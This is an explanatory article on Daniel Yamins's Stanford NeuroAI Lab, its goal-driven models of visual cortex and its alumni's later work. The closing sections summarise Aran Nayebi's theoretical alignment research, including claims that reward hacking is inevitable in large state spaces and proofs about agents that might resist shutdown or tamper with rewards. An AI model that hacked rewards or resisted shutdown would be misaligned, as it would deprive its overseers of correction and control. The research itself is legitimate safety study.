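# Daniel Yamins's influence through the Stanford NeuroAI Lab and its alumni

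## What did Yamins's lab teach, and who trained there?

Daniel Yamins, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford University, has led the Stanford Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Stanford NeuroAI Lab) since September 2016. NeuroAI covers both AI models of the brain and AI inspired by the brain. The lab uses a method called goal-driven modelling, in which researchers train artificial neural networks on tasks that an animal must solve, such as recognising objects, and then test whether activity inside the networks predicts activity recorded from brains. Several people who learned this method in the lab now run their own groups or work in industry, and two of them, Aran Nayebi and Nick Haber, later took up AI safety.

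According to the Stanford NeuroAI Lab's page, Yamins earned a BA in mathematics and a PhD in applied mathematics at Harvard, then held a postdoctoral position in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked out the lab's best-known idea at MIT with the neuroscientist James DiCarlo, before the lab existed.

### How goal-driven modelling works

When a monkey or a person looks at an object, signals pass through a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. The chain starts at V1, where neurons respond to edges, and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the activity of a group of neurons is enough to identify the object. By the mid-2000s researchers had decent models of V1 but poor ones of V4 and IT. Designing a model by hand was hard because nobody knew which features the higher areas compute. Deep networks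 fitted directly to recordings did badly on new images, because an experiment could measure responses to perhaps 10,000 images, far too few to determine the network's parameters.

Yamins and DiCarlo got the parameters from somewhere else. Labelled photographs are cheap compared with neural recordings, and whatever IT computes, it has to support object recognition. So they optimised for recognition first and brought in the neurons only at the end:

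1. Choose a task, a class of network architectures and a learning rule. For the ventral stream the task is sorting objects into categories. The architecture is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each apply the same small filters all over the image. The usual learning rule is backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.
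2. Train the network on the task, with no neural data at all.
3. Freeze it. Nothing inside the network changes after this point.
4. Show the network the images that the animal saw. For each recorded neuron, use linear regression on some of those images to find the weighted sum of network units that best reproduces the neuron's responses.
5. Use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and score the prediction.

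If $m_i(x)$ is the response of unit $i$ to image $x$, the predicted response of a neuron is

$$\hat{r}(x) = \sum_i c_i \, m_i(x)$$

and the regression sets only the coefficients $c_i$. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the prediction explains on the held-out images, corrected for the neuron's own variability from one showing of an image to the next, since no model can predict noise. The median score over all recorded sites is the model's neural predictivity for that brain area.

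Two monkeys do not have matching neurons, but each neuron in one animal's IT plausibly behaves roughly like a weighted sum of neurons in the other's. The map is therefore linear, which gives the network the same flexibility that a second monkey would need. A more flexible map could do the hard computation itself, so a good score would be weak evidence about the network.

### The 2014 experiment

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) ran the first big test of the idea in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques, which viewed 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. Every image showed an object from one of eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes, tables) on an unrelated background, with varying position, size and angle.

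The researchers then generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured how well each one categorised the objects and how well it predicted IT. Among about 2,000 networks drawn at random, the two measures correlated at 0.55. Among another 2,000 or so produced by a search for good categorisers, the correlation rose to 0.78. A further search selected networks directly for their fit to IT. These networks categorised objects less well than the best categorisers, which predicted IT just as well.

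The researchers drew the networks' filter weights at random instead of having the networks learn them by backpropagation, so "training" is a loose word for this part of the study. The ranges for those weights were among each model's 57 parameters, and the search picked out good settings of those parameters. Of the ingredients in step 1, the researchers tested the learning rule least in the 2014 paper.

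In the second half of the study, an automated search combined deeper networks into a four-layer model with 1,250 output units. The search used separate images with different objects and backgrounds. The resulting model recognised objects as accurately as was possible from the IT recordings. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double that of the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative model.

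Yamins and colleagues found that the network predicted IT significantly better than a hypothetical observer with perfect access to the category labels, so knowing an object's category does not fully explain the network's success. The V4 result is even harder to dismiss, because nobody had optimised any layer to resemble V4 and category labels explain practically none of V4's activity.

The study used only two animals and left half of the explainable variance in IT unexplained, but *STSBench*, a 2026 dataset paper on a different visual pathway, still describes it as a landmark.

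### How good is a score of 50%?

Nayebi, who did his PhD in the lab, thinks that scores like these make the models look worse than they are. He made the case on Paul Middlebrooks's podcast "Brain Inspired", in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (2025). When he and his colleagues began working with a standard macaque benchmark called HVM in 2016 and 2017, models explained 50% or 60% of the variance. That left what looked like a large gap for behaviour as simple as an animal staring at a picture.

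The usual correction removes only the noise within one animal, but brains also differ from each other. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's with the same method also falls short of 100%. Nayebi proposes using this animal-to-animal figure as the ceiling, and by that standard the models scored about 90%.

The lower number measures how much of a neuron's repeatable behaviour the model captures, and the higher one measures how close the model comes to predicting that neuron as well as a second monkey's neurons do. A low ceiling could also be an artefact of recording too few neurons in each animal, but Nayebi says that when he and his colleagues extrapolated to more neurons and more images, the ceiling levelled off. He concludes that this dataset leaves models little room to improve and that the field needs harder ones, not that object recognition is solved.

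### From MIT to Stanford

The 2014 paper by Yamins and colleagues lists MIT addresses for all six authors. Yamins was still at MIT in early 2016, when he and DiCarlo reviewed the approach and reduced it to the three choices in step 1: architecture, task and learning rule. They openly acknowledged its problems: the cortex is unlikely to run exact backpropagation, no infant gets millions of labelled pictures, a network in which signals only flow forward has no working memory, and nothing in a standard network determines where on the cortical sheet a given unit should sit. They also addressed the objection that a deep network is a black box, so using one to model the brain replaces one thing nobody understands with another. They replied that researchers can probe a network easily and without limit, and that the task gives a reason why the neurons respond as they do.

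In March 2016, Yamins and DiCarlo published *Eight open questions in the computational modeling of higher sensory cortex*, a list of problems for the next five years. The Stanford lab opened six months later, and its students went on to work on several of the gaps in the review: Chengxu Zhuang on learning without labels, Nayebi on recurrent connections and learning rules, and Eshed Margalit on the spatial layout of the visual cortex. This is decent evidence that Yamins brought a research programme with him, but it is equally evidence for DiCarlo's influence, since he co-wrote the programme.

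According to Stanford University's profile page *Daniel Yamins*, the lab was founded on two hypotheses. The first is that studying how the brain solves computational problems will lead to better AI algorithms, and the second is that better AI algorithms will also be better models of the brain. The 2014 result supports the second, at least for vision. The best support for the first is that convolutional networks descend from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex in the 1950s, long before Yamins's work.

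Yamins also teaches the approach in a course, "Large-Scale Neural Network Modeling for Neuroscience". Lecture slides on the Stanford University course site include another result from his time with DiCarlo, that a network trained to categorise objects regardless of their position also got better at estimating that position, although it wasn't trained to do so.

### The trainees

The roles, dates and co-advisers below come from the lab's page. The page's list of current positions is out of date (it still lists Nayebi and Zhuang at MIT), so the last column uses other sources where available.

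| Name | Role in the lab | Co-adviser | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aran Nayebi | PhD student, 2016–2022 | Surya Ganguli | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Chengxu Zhuang | PhD student, 2016–2022 | None listed | Research scientist, Meta (unconfirmed) |
| Nick Haber | Postdoc, 2017–2019 | None listed | Assistant professor, Stanford Graduate School of Education (lab's page only) |
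| Damian Mrowca | PhD student, 2016–2021 | Fei-Fei Li | None found |
| Daniel Bear | Postdoc, 2018–2023 | None listed | Vice president for AI, Noetik (third-party listings) |
| Eshed Margalit | PhD student, finished 2022 | Kalanit Grill-Spector | Noetik (lab's page only) |

Judy Fan was a postdoc in the lab from 2017 to 2019 and now has her own lab in Stanford's psychology department. Tyler Bonnen finished a PhD in 2023 under Yamins and Anthony Wagner, then went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral fellow. The lab's page is the only source for both of them, too.

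Nayebi's post is the best documented. Carnegie Mellon University lists it on its page *Aran Nayebi* and gives him the same title in an August 2026 article. The evidence for Zhuang's career is much weaker. IQ.wiki's *Chengxu Zhuang*, an entry in a third-party wiki, places him at MIT until 2024, then at OpenAI working on ChatGPT's voice mode, and on Meta's "Superintelligence" team from 2025. The bibliography dblp's *Chengxu Zhuang* lists two papers from 2024 with Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas, the MIT researchers named in the wiki, which is consistent with his time at MIT. No page from Zhuang or Meta turned up to confirm the OpenAI and Meta jobs.

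Bear and Margalit both went to Noetik, a company that develops machine-learning models to match cancer patients with treatments. Summify's *Dan Bear*, an index of podcast appearances, gives Bear's title as vice president of AI, and The Org's *Daniel Bear*, a directory of company staff, also lists him as a vice president, but AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Daniel Bear* lists him as a co-founder. The Summify index includes an episode about training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to reduce the failure rate of cancer trials. Noetik works on oncology, not models of the brain, so any influence the lab had there came through general skill with neural networks, and perhaps through friendship, since the two men overlapped in the lab for about four years.

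### Whose influence?

Three of the four PhD students in the table had a second adviser who specialised in something close to the student's own subject. Ganguli is a theorist of neural computation. Li's group built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that much of computer vision came to depend on. Grill-Spector studies the human visual cortex, and the 2014 paper cites her work on the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects. Margalit had studied that region before he came to Stanford. The credit for his later work on how the visual cortex is laid out cannot be divided cleanly between Yamins, Grill-Spector and his own earlier interests.

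Yamins's influence is easiest to judge in Zhuang's case. Stanford University's page *Chengxu Zhuang* lists Yamins as his only adviser, and Zhuang joined the lab in the month it opened, straight from an undergraduate degree. Yamins's influence on the postdocs is harder to judge because they arrived with doctorates from elsewhere, Haber's in mathematics and Bear's in neuroscience.

Nayebi's own account shows that influence can be hard to trace. He told Middlebrooks that before his PhD he had worked in the Stanford lab of Steve Baccus, who studies the retina. Two students there were building a convolutional model of the retina, which had begun as a project for a deep learning class that Li helped to teach. Nayebi first heard of Yamins's work at one of Baccus's lab meetings, a year or more after the MIT paper came out. He had not yet met Yamins, but he was already modelling neurons with the same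 kind of network.

The ideas Nayebi took from his PhD are closer to Yamins's programme. In the interview, he summarises his whole thesis as the claim that the combination of task, architecture and learning rule is a useful way to study many brain areas and species, not only the macaque's ventral stream. Those three choices come from the 2016 review. But when Middlebrooks guessed that Nayebi shared DiCarlo's idea of reverse-engineering the brain, Nayebi agreed that his own idea was closest to DiCarlo's.

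## How did the trainees change the goal-driven approach?

Zhuang, Nayebi and Margalit kept the final test, in which a frozen network has to predict recorded brain activity, but changed how the network was trained. Haber, Mrowca and Bear changed the task from naming objects to predicting what objects will do, and mostly tested their networks on physics and behaviour instead of neural recordings.

### Learning without labels

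By the late 2010s, goal-driven models were usually trained on ImageNet, with its 1.2 million labelled photographs. *Unsupervised models of the brain* (2021), a review post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, estimates that an infant could get that many labels only if someone named an object every five seconds, three hours a day, for more than a year.

Zhuang asked whether a network could become equally brain-like through self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. In *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019) compared six tasks that need no category labels. Three use one image at a time: working out how two patches were arranged, colouring in a grey picture, and estimating depth. The other three compare many images. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and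 training moves the points. In the most successful version, local aggregation, each image's point moves towards points that are already close and away from those further off, so similar pictures form clusters without being labelled.

Networks trained on the single-image tasks predicted V4 well but not IT. Networks trained on the comparison tasks predicted both areas well, and local aggregation did slightly better than training with labels. However, when the researchers used the local aggregation network to sort objects, its errors were less like those of people and monkeys than the label-trained network's were. They then added labels for 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 pictures, a number they took to be realistic for a young child. The errors became more like those of primates but still didn't fully match them.

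The full study, *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2021), reported that the best unsupervised methods predicted responses along the ventral stream at least as accurately as the best supervised ones. Zhuang and colleagues also trained networks on video from cameras that children wore on their heads, and these networks still developed brain-like features.

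Outside the lab, Konkle and Alvarez at Harvard found that a network trained to tell individual images apart matched human brain scans about as well as networks trained on categories (*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, 2022). According to xcorr, their preprint also showed that a network's ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted its fit to the scans, which complicates the correlation that Yamins found in 2014. Because the two groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time, using closely related machine-learning algorithms, the field would probably have dropped labels a little later without Zhuang.

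The head-camera result has held up less well. According to *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, a later paper from the lab by Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), self-supervised models trained on children's video improve on older methods but do much worse than similar models trained on curated photographs. Zhuang had removed the need for labels, but good performance still depended on an unnaturally tidy set of pictures.

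### Recurrent connections, and a smaller brain

Unlike a standard feedforward network, the visual cortex has many connections within each area and from later areas back to earlier ones. A neuron's response to a still picture also changes over 100 to 200 milliseconds. In *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*, Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018) asked whether adding both kinds of connection would help a network recognise objects, and whether the network would also predict the timing of neural responses.

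In their models, one time step stands for 10 milliseconds, roughly the time a signal takes to get from one cortical area to the next. The state $H$ of layer $\ell$ follows the rule

$$H^{\ell}_{t+1} = C_\ell\left(F_\ell(R_t),\; H^{\ell}_t\right)$$

where $R_t$ stands for the outputs of the other layers at time $t$, $F_\ell$ combines the ones that feed into this layer, and $C_\ell$ is a small recurrent circuit that mixes this input with the layer's own previous state.

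Off-the-shelf circuits hardly helped, and making the ordinary network wider or deeper improved accuracy more with fewer added parameters. A circuit did help when it combined gating, where the current state controls how much new input gets in, with bypassing, where the first wave of input passes through unchanged. The researchers then ran an automated search over thousands of circuits and feedback connections. More than 80% of the designs in its first, random phase either learned nothing or became unstable. They took a model of middling performance from the later part of the search and trained it fully. It reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet with 15.5 million parameters, against 73.1% for ResNet-34, a standard network with nearly twice as many layers and 21.8 million parameters.

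For the neural test, the researchers used a single linear map for all time points, so the changes over time had to come from the network. The recurrent model predicted V4 and IT as well as or better than its feedforward counterpart in almost every 10-millisecond window. But averaged over images, its advantage was substantial only after the feedforward network had stopped responding, soon after the picture disappeared. The early part of the response apparently needs little recurrence. A control model in which each unit's activity simply faded fitted the late responses in V4 and posterior IT less well than the recurrent model did, so a slow fade does not fully explain the recurrent model's advantage.

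In 2022 Nayebi and colleagues published a longer study, *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream Mediate a Trade-Off Between Task Performance and Network Size During Core Object Recognition*. They think recurrence lets a brain of limited size do the work of a deeper one. Their argument is about how accurate a network is for its size, so it doesn't depend on ResNet-34 being a strong competitor in computer vision, which it hasn't been for years.

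Nayebi next studied the mouse. The standard approach, deep networks trained on object categories, had predicted its visual cortex poorly. Mice have blurry sight and a shallower hierarchy of visual areas, and nobody supposes that their vision is mainly for sorting objects into a thousand categories. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation*, therefore used images of only 64 by 64 pixels, shallow networks and self-supervised training.

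Each change improved the fit. In macaques, networks trained with and without labels had matched the neural data about equally well, but in mice the self-supervised networks were clearly better. They also transferred better to new scenes and to a navigation task with rewards. Nayebi and colleagues concluded that the mouse has a general-purpose visual system that uses few resources, whereas primate vision is more oriented towards categories. The neural data were responses to still images, which limits the findings because mice mostly use their eyes while moving around. Still, this is probably the best example of using goal-driven modelling to learn about an animal, because Nayebi worked out which ingredients to change from how the primate model failed.

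### Where each unit sits

In V1, neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to edges at similar angles, and the preferred angle rotates around points called pinwheels. Further along the ventral stream, neurons that respond to faces, bodies or places are clustered in patches.

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, gave each unit a fixed position on a simulated sheet of cortex, one sheet per layer, with sizes based on the human brain. They then trained the network to minimise a combined loss:

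$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \, SL_\ell$$

The task loss comes from SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network to produce similar outputs for them and different outputs for other photographs. The spatial loss $SL_\ell$ is low when nearby units on layer $\ell$'s sheet respond more alike than distant units. The weight $\alpha$, set to 0.25 for every layer, controls how much the layout matters.

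Both kinds of map appeared even though nothing in the network's training specified pinwheels or faces. An early layer developed a smooth map of edge angles with 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per unit of area, compared with about 3.1 in macaques. A late layer developed patches for categories such as faces and places, similar in number and size to those in the human ventral temporal cortex, the counterpart of the monkey's IT. The arrangement was partly wrong, because the model had two features that human brains lack: a large central place patch with face patches on either side, and patches for objects.

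Adding the spatial loss lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier reading the network's features from 48.5% to 43.9%. Margalit and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ by comparing models with the brain data, so the match isn't a pure prediction. Still, roughly the same value worked for two distant areas and several different measurements, which gives the match some support. At that value, a network trained on labelled categories instead of with SimCLR produced no category patches. This is stronger evidence for self-supervision than Zhuang's near-tie between self-supervised and supervised models.

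The most awkward finding for the lab's general method is that, with the usual linear regression, the topographic network predicted neural responses no better than networks without any layout. It did clearly better only when the researchers had to match single units to single voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures). Linear regression uses a weighted sum of many units, which can hide the differences that Margalit was interested in.

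According to the paper, Hyodong Lee, DiCarlo and Yamins came up with the original idea, and Margalit and Dawn Finzi did the analyses.

Other groups have since worked on the problem. At Georgia Tech, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) introduced a different spatial loss in *TopoNets*. They say it sacrifices little performance and also works in language models. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to describe another map for such models to explain, a gradient across areas that respond to bodies, hands, tools and other objects people can handle.

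### From recognising to predicting

Infants also learn by poking things to see what happens. In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce this in a simulated room with a few objects and no outside reward. Their agent had two networks. One, the world model, learned to predict the consequences of the agent's actions. The other learned to predict the world model's error for each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with high predicted error.

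The agent first learned how its own movements changed the view. As that became predictable, it turned to the objects and eventually started gathering them together. The features it learned this way were also useful for detecting, locating and recognising objects. But an agent rewarded for prediction error can watch a screen of random noise forever, because the noise never becomes predictable. Kim, Sano and colleagues, including Haber and Yamins, addressed this in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) by rewarding the agent for how much its world model improves, so it stops attending to noise.

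In *Flexible Neural Representation for Physics Prediction*, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) predicted how objects would move by representing each one as a collection of particles, grouped into larger and larger parts. A network passed information about forces and collisions along the links between particles and parts, then predicted where every particle would go next. The same network could handle rigid blocks, soft bodies and cloth. But it received the particles' positions directly from a simulator, so it didn't have to work them out from images.

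Physion, a benchmark that Bear, Mrowca, Fan, Yamins and colleagues published in 2021, showed how much that shortcut mattered. People and models see the start of a simulated scene and predict whether one object will touch another. The eight kinds of scene include toppling dominoes, rolling objects and falling cloth. Particle-based models with access to the simulator's physical state came closest to human judgements. Models that worked from images fell far short of human accuracy, though the ones that represented separate objects did better than most. Extracting the objects from the images was evidently harder than predicting how they would move.

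Bear's answer was counterfactual world modelling. In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) trained one network on pairs of video frames a fraction of a second apart. The network receives the whole first frame and only 1% of the second, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second are useful mainly as clues about what has moved. After training, changing those patches changes the motion the network predicts.

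A user can then extract information by changing an input and comparing the two predictions:

- To measure motion, add a small mark to one spot in the first frame. The place where the predicted second frame changes is where that spot has gone.
- To find an object, copy one of its patches into the second frame at a slightly shifted position. The network fills in a scene in which the rest of the object has moved too, and whatever moved along with the patch belongs to the object.

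Neither procedure needs labels or any further training. Physion's image-based models had lacked a good way of finding objects, and these procedures provide one with little work beyond training a network to predict video. The network's main weakness was blurry predictions. It gave a single best guess, so if a ball might roll left or right, it predicted a blend of both.

### Probabilistic Structure Integration and the return to the brain

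The lab's successor to this system predicts a range of possibilities. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, to which Bear contributed as an alumnus, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) divided video into patches and trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters to assign a probability to each possible content of any patch. The model can do this from any selection of other patches and in any order. They trained it on 3 million clips, which the system converted into about 1.4 trillion small units called tokens.

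Bear's way of measuring motion carries over with one change. If $f_0$ is the original first frame, $\tilde{f}_0$ the frame with a mark added, and $f_1^{R}$ the visible patches of the second frame, the marked spot has moved to the patch

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j} \; \mathrm{KL}\left(\Psi_j[\tilde{f}_0, f_1^{R}],\; \Psi_j[f_0, f_1^{R}]\right)$$

Here $\Psi_j$ is the model's probability distribution for patch $j$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The comparison now uses the full distributions instead of a blurry average of the possible outcomes.

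On DAVIS, a benchmark of real videos, the share of tracked points that landed close enough to their true position rose from 26.3% for counterfactual world modelling to 65.2%. SEA-RAFT, a network trained specifically on labelled motion, scored 58.7%. On synthetic videos, SEA-RAFT scored slightly higher, at 84.6% against 81.7%.

The new idea was the "integration" in the name, for which Kotar and colleagues turned the extracted motion into a new kind of token, mixed it into the training sequences and continued training the same model. The model could then predict motion directly or take a desired motion as an instruction. Image quality rose from 14.5 to 18.3 decibels on a standard measure when the model generated a known scene from a new viewpoint. In principle the cycle can repeat with depth and objects, but the training experiment covered only motion. They compared the model with other computer-vision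 systems, so by this point the work had moved some way from goal-driven modelling.

Aw and colleagues brought it back in April 2026 and also returned to Zhuang's problem with children's video. They trained a model of Bear's type on 868 hours of head-camera recordings from 34 young children, about three months of waking life. The model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away, and was competitive with specialised, label-trained systems at tracking motion. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Performance fell sharply when the researchers hid patches evenly across both frames, so the model depends heavily on the lopsided masking from 2023.

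They also ran the lab's old test of switching from the usual training data to children's video. This lowered neural predictivity in the higher visual areas by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, a leading self-supervised video model, but by only 1.5% to 2.1% for their model, which closes much of the gap that Zhuang left. However, the model again makes single best guesses, so the blur has returned, and it doesn't learn what things are called. People also wrote its procedures for extracting depth, motion and objects. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired equivalents into the brain, which is possible, but they have no direct evidence.

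### Whiskers and zebrafish

Nayebi's group at Carnegie Mellon has applied the same approach to touch. In *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Chung, Shen and colleagues trained networks to identify objects from the forces on a simulated array of rodent whiskers. Convolutional networks with recurrent connections, developed from the 2018 designs, did better than feedforward networks and state-space models, a newer type of network for sequences. They also explained essentially all the explainable variation in recordings from the part of the rodent cortex that processes touch. Self-supervised training matched labelled training, as it had in macaque vision. As with the old macaque benchmark, researchers will need richer recordings to tell how good these models are.

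The zebrafish study is closer to Haber's curious agents. When a larval zebrafish in virtual reality finds that swimming no longer moves it forward, it struggles for a while, gives up, and later tries again. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, also at NeurIPS 2025, Keller and colleagues built a simulated fish whose only reward comes from comparing two world models. One keeps learning, and the other is a fixed memory of how the world normally works. The mismatch between them drives the fish to explore, and because the memory doesn't change, the drive neither fades nor gets stuck on noise.

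The simulated fish switched between effort and passivity much as real fish do. Its internal activity also accounted for the explainable variation in recordings from across the real fish's brain, including recordings from glia, non-neuronal cells that help trigger passivity. Keller and colleagues trained the agent without behavioural or neural data. Curiosity had produced infant-like play in Haber's 2018 agents, but nobody had compared those agents with brain recordings. The zebrafish agent matched such recordings, though only for one behaviour in one very small animal.

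## How did alumni come to work on AI alignment and safety?

Nayebi and Haber came to AI safety in different ways. Nayebi proves theorems about alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to human intentions and values. Haber studies what chatbots say to people in distress.

In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Nayebi says he wants to turn AI existential safety into a "provable science". He favours theorems partly because he thinks nobody should run a dangerous agent in the real world to find out what it does. The institute lists him under Carnegie Mellon University.

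### Alignment as a conversation

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, about $M$ tasks. Each task has $D$ possible states and an objective $f$, which gives every state a score from 0 to 1. One objective might be how harmless an answer is. Each agent starts with its own prior (a probability for every state) and some private information about which state is the true one. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates of the score, and each announcement lets the others rule out some states. They have reached agreement when, for every task $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

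$$\Pr\left(\left|E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]\right| \le \varepsilon\right) > 1 - \delta$$

where $E_i[f_j]$ is agent $i$'s estimate after the conversation. The estimates may differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ limits the chance of failure.

The idea goes back to the economist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that rational agents with a shared prior cannot disagree once they all know each other's estimates. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages approximate agreement takes. Nayebi drops the shared prior, using work by Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet, and allows many tasks and agents. He proves that agreement is always possible within

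$$O\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

messages. The first term covers the messages the agents need to arrive at a shared prior. After that they follow Aaronson's procedure, which gives the second term. The high powers of $M$ and $N$ come from requiring every pair to agree on every task, even when messages have to travel the long way round a ring of agents.

For one task and two agents, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and constants ignored, an early version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gave a bound that grows as $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$, or $D$ + 10,000. The current theorem grows the same way. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, $D$ is $2^{30}$, or about a billion possible states. If the agents share a prior, Aaronson's bound of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ gives about 1,000 messages regardless of $D$, so almost all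 of the billion comes from starting with different priors.

### Does this make alignment intractable?

An upper bound of a billion messages only guarantees that one particular procedure will finish within that many. Another procedure might need far fewer, so the bound doesn't show that the problem is hard. To show that, a theorem has to give a lower bound that applies to every possible procedure.

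Nayebi's general lower bound is $\Omega(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits in the worst case, or about 13 bits for the same example. It doesn't include $D$. A bound with $D$ applies only if each bit the agents send shifts probabilities by a limited factor and they build a shared prior by Hellman and Samet's conditions. They then need at least on the order of $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits, where $\nu$ measures how far apart their priors are.

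Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the general bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so a thousand values take about a thousand times as much work as one. The task becomes hopeless if there are astronomically many values, such as a separate one for every state of the world. Nayebi mentions that case, but the theorem doesn't show that human values are that numerous.

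After Nayebi summarised his results on the forum LessWrong on 8 December 2025, a reader raised a related objection. A language model might learn most human values during pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, so that people would only have to point to them. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed but said that pretraining already supplies about $10^{15}$ bits and that these bits are easy to obtain. At 13 bits per value, again ignoring constants, that would cover roughly 75 trillion values. Actual procedures may need far more than the minimum, but the general bound alone doesn't make human values impossible to learn.

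The results for agents with limited computing power look much worse. In Nayebi's example, two agents share a prior and have very loose tolerances, but the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 digits for the number of atoms in the universe. That count is another upper bound for his procedure, so it doesn't rule out a faster way to reach agreement.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound for agents that learn about each other by sampling. If their priors differ only on an extremely rare event, with probability around $e^{-D}$, they need on the order of $e^D$ samples to find the difference. He takes this to mean that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what people wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces, because limited testing will miss some rare states. He recommends focusing tests on the states where failure would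 do the most harm. This is sensible advice even if real tasks don't resemble his worst case.

### Five ranked objectives

If aligning an AI system with a long list of values takes a lot of resources, one option is to look for a short list that most people could accept. Nayebi proposes corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for corrigibility: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent its shutdown, doesn't try to cause its shutdown, builds only successors that also comply, and otherwise does its job.

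Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies these requirements in a game. An assistant and a person each see part of the situation. The assistant can send a message, and then acts, waits for approval or shuts itself down. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches it off. Nayebi first proves that no single ordinary reward can guarantee all five requirements in every environment, because some environments offer a way to tamper with the reward, or make staying on more rewarding than shutting down. He therefore splits the reward into five objectives, in strict order of priority:

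1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting down unprompted.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
5. The task itself, with a limit on how much reward it can give.

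The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, with gaps between the weights large enough to enforce the order. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions in the easiest case. Acting without approval then loses 14 points on deference alone, and the task reward can make up at most 2.

For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and then does the task as well as those limits allow. This holds however irrational the person is. The result is not very surprising, since the top objective rewards the assistant for waiting, but the proof is useful because it shows that these five objectives are enough and how large the gaps have to be. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, his slides for a UK AI Security Institute conference, Nayebi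 (2025) contrasted this with earlier proposals. For example, a large enough task reward can outweigh a fixed penalty for resisting shutdown, and an agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown may build successors that aren't.

A corrigible assistant can still do harm if nobody is paying attention. To guarantee that the person is no worse off on average, Nayebi has to assume that an overseer always switches the assistant off when its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

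### What happens over many steps?

Nayebi extends the result to agents that take many steps and create other agents, which inherit the same five objectives. Here a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. Over $T$ steps, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

$$\varepsilon_\gamma \, C_\Delta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t}$$

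where $\varepsilon_\gamma$ combines the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning, and $C_\Delta$ depends on the gaps between the weights.

The proof requires every safety margin to be larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum reward. One of those margins can't exceed the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$ because the three weights above it are larger. So the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means the theorem covers only agents that give little weight to future rewards. Researchers who train agents usually set $\gamma$ above 0.9.

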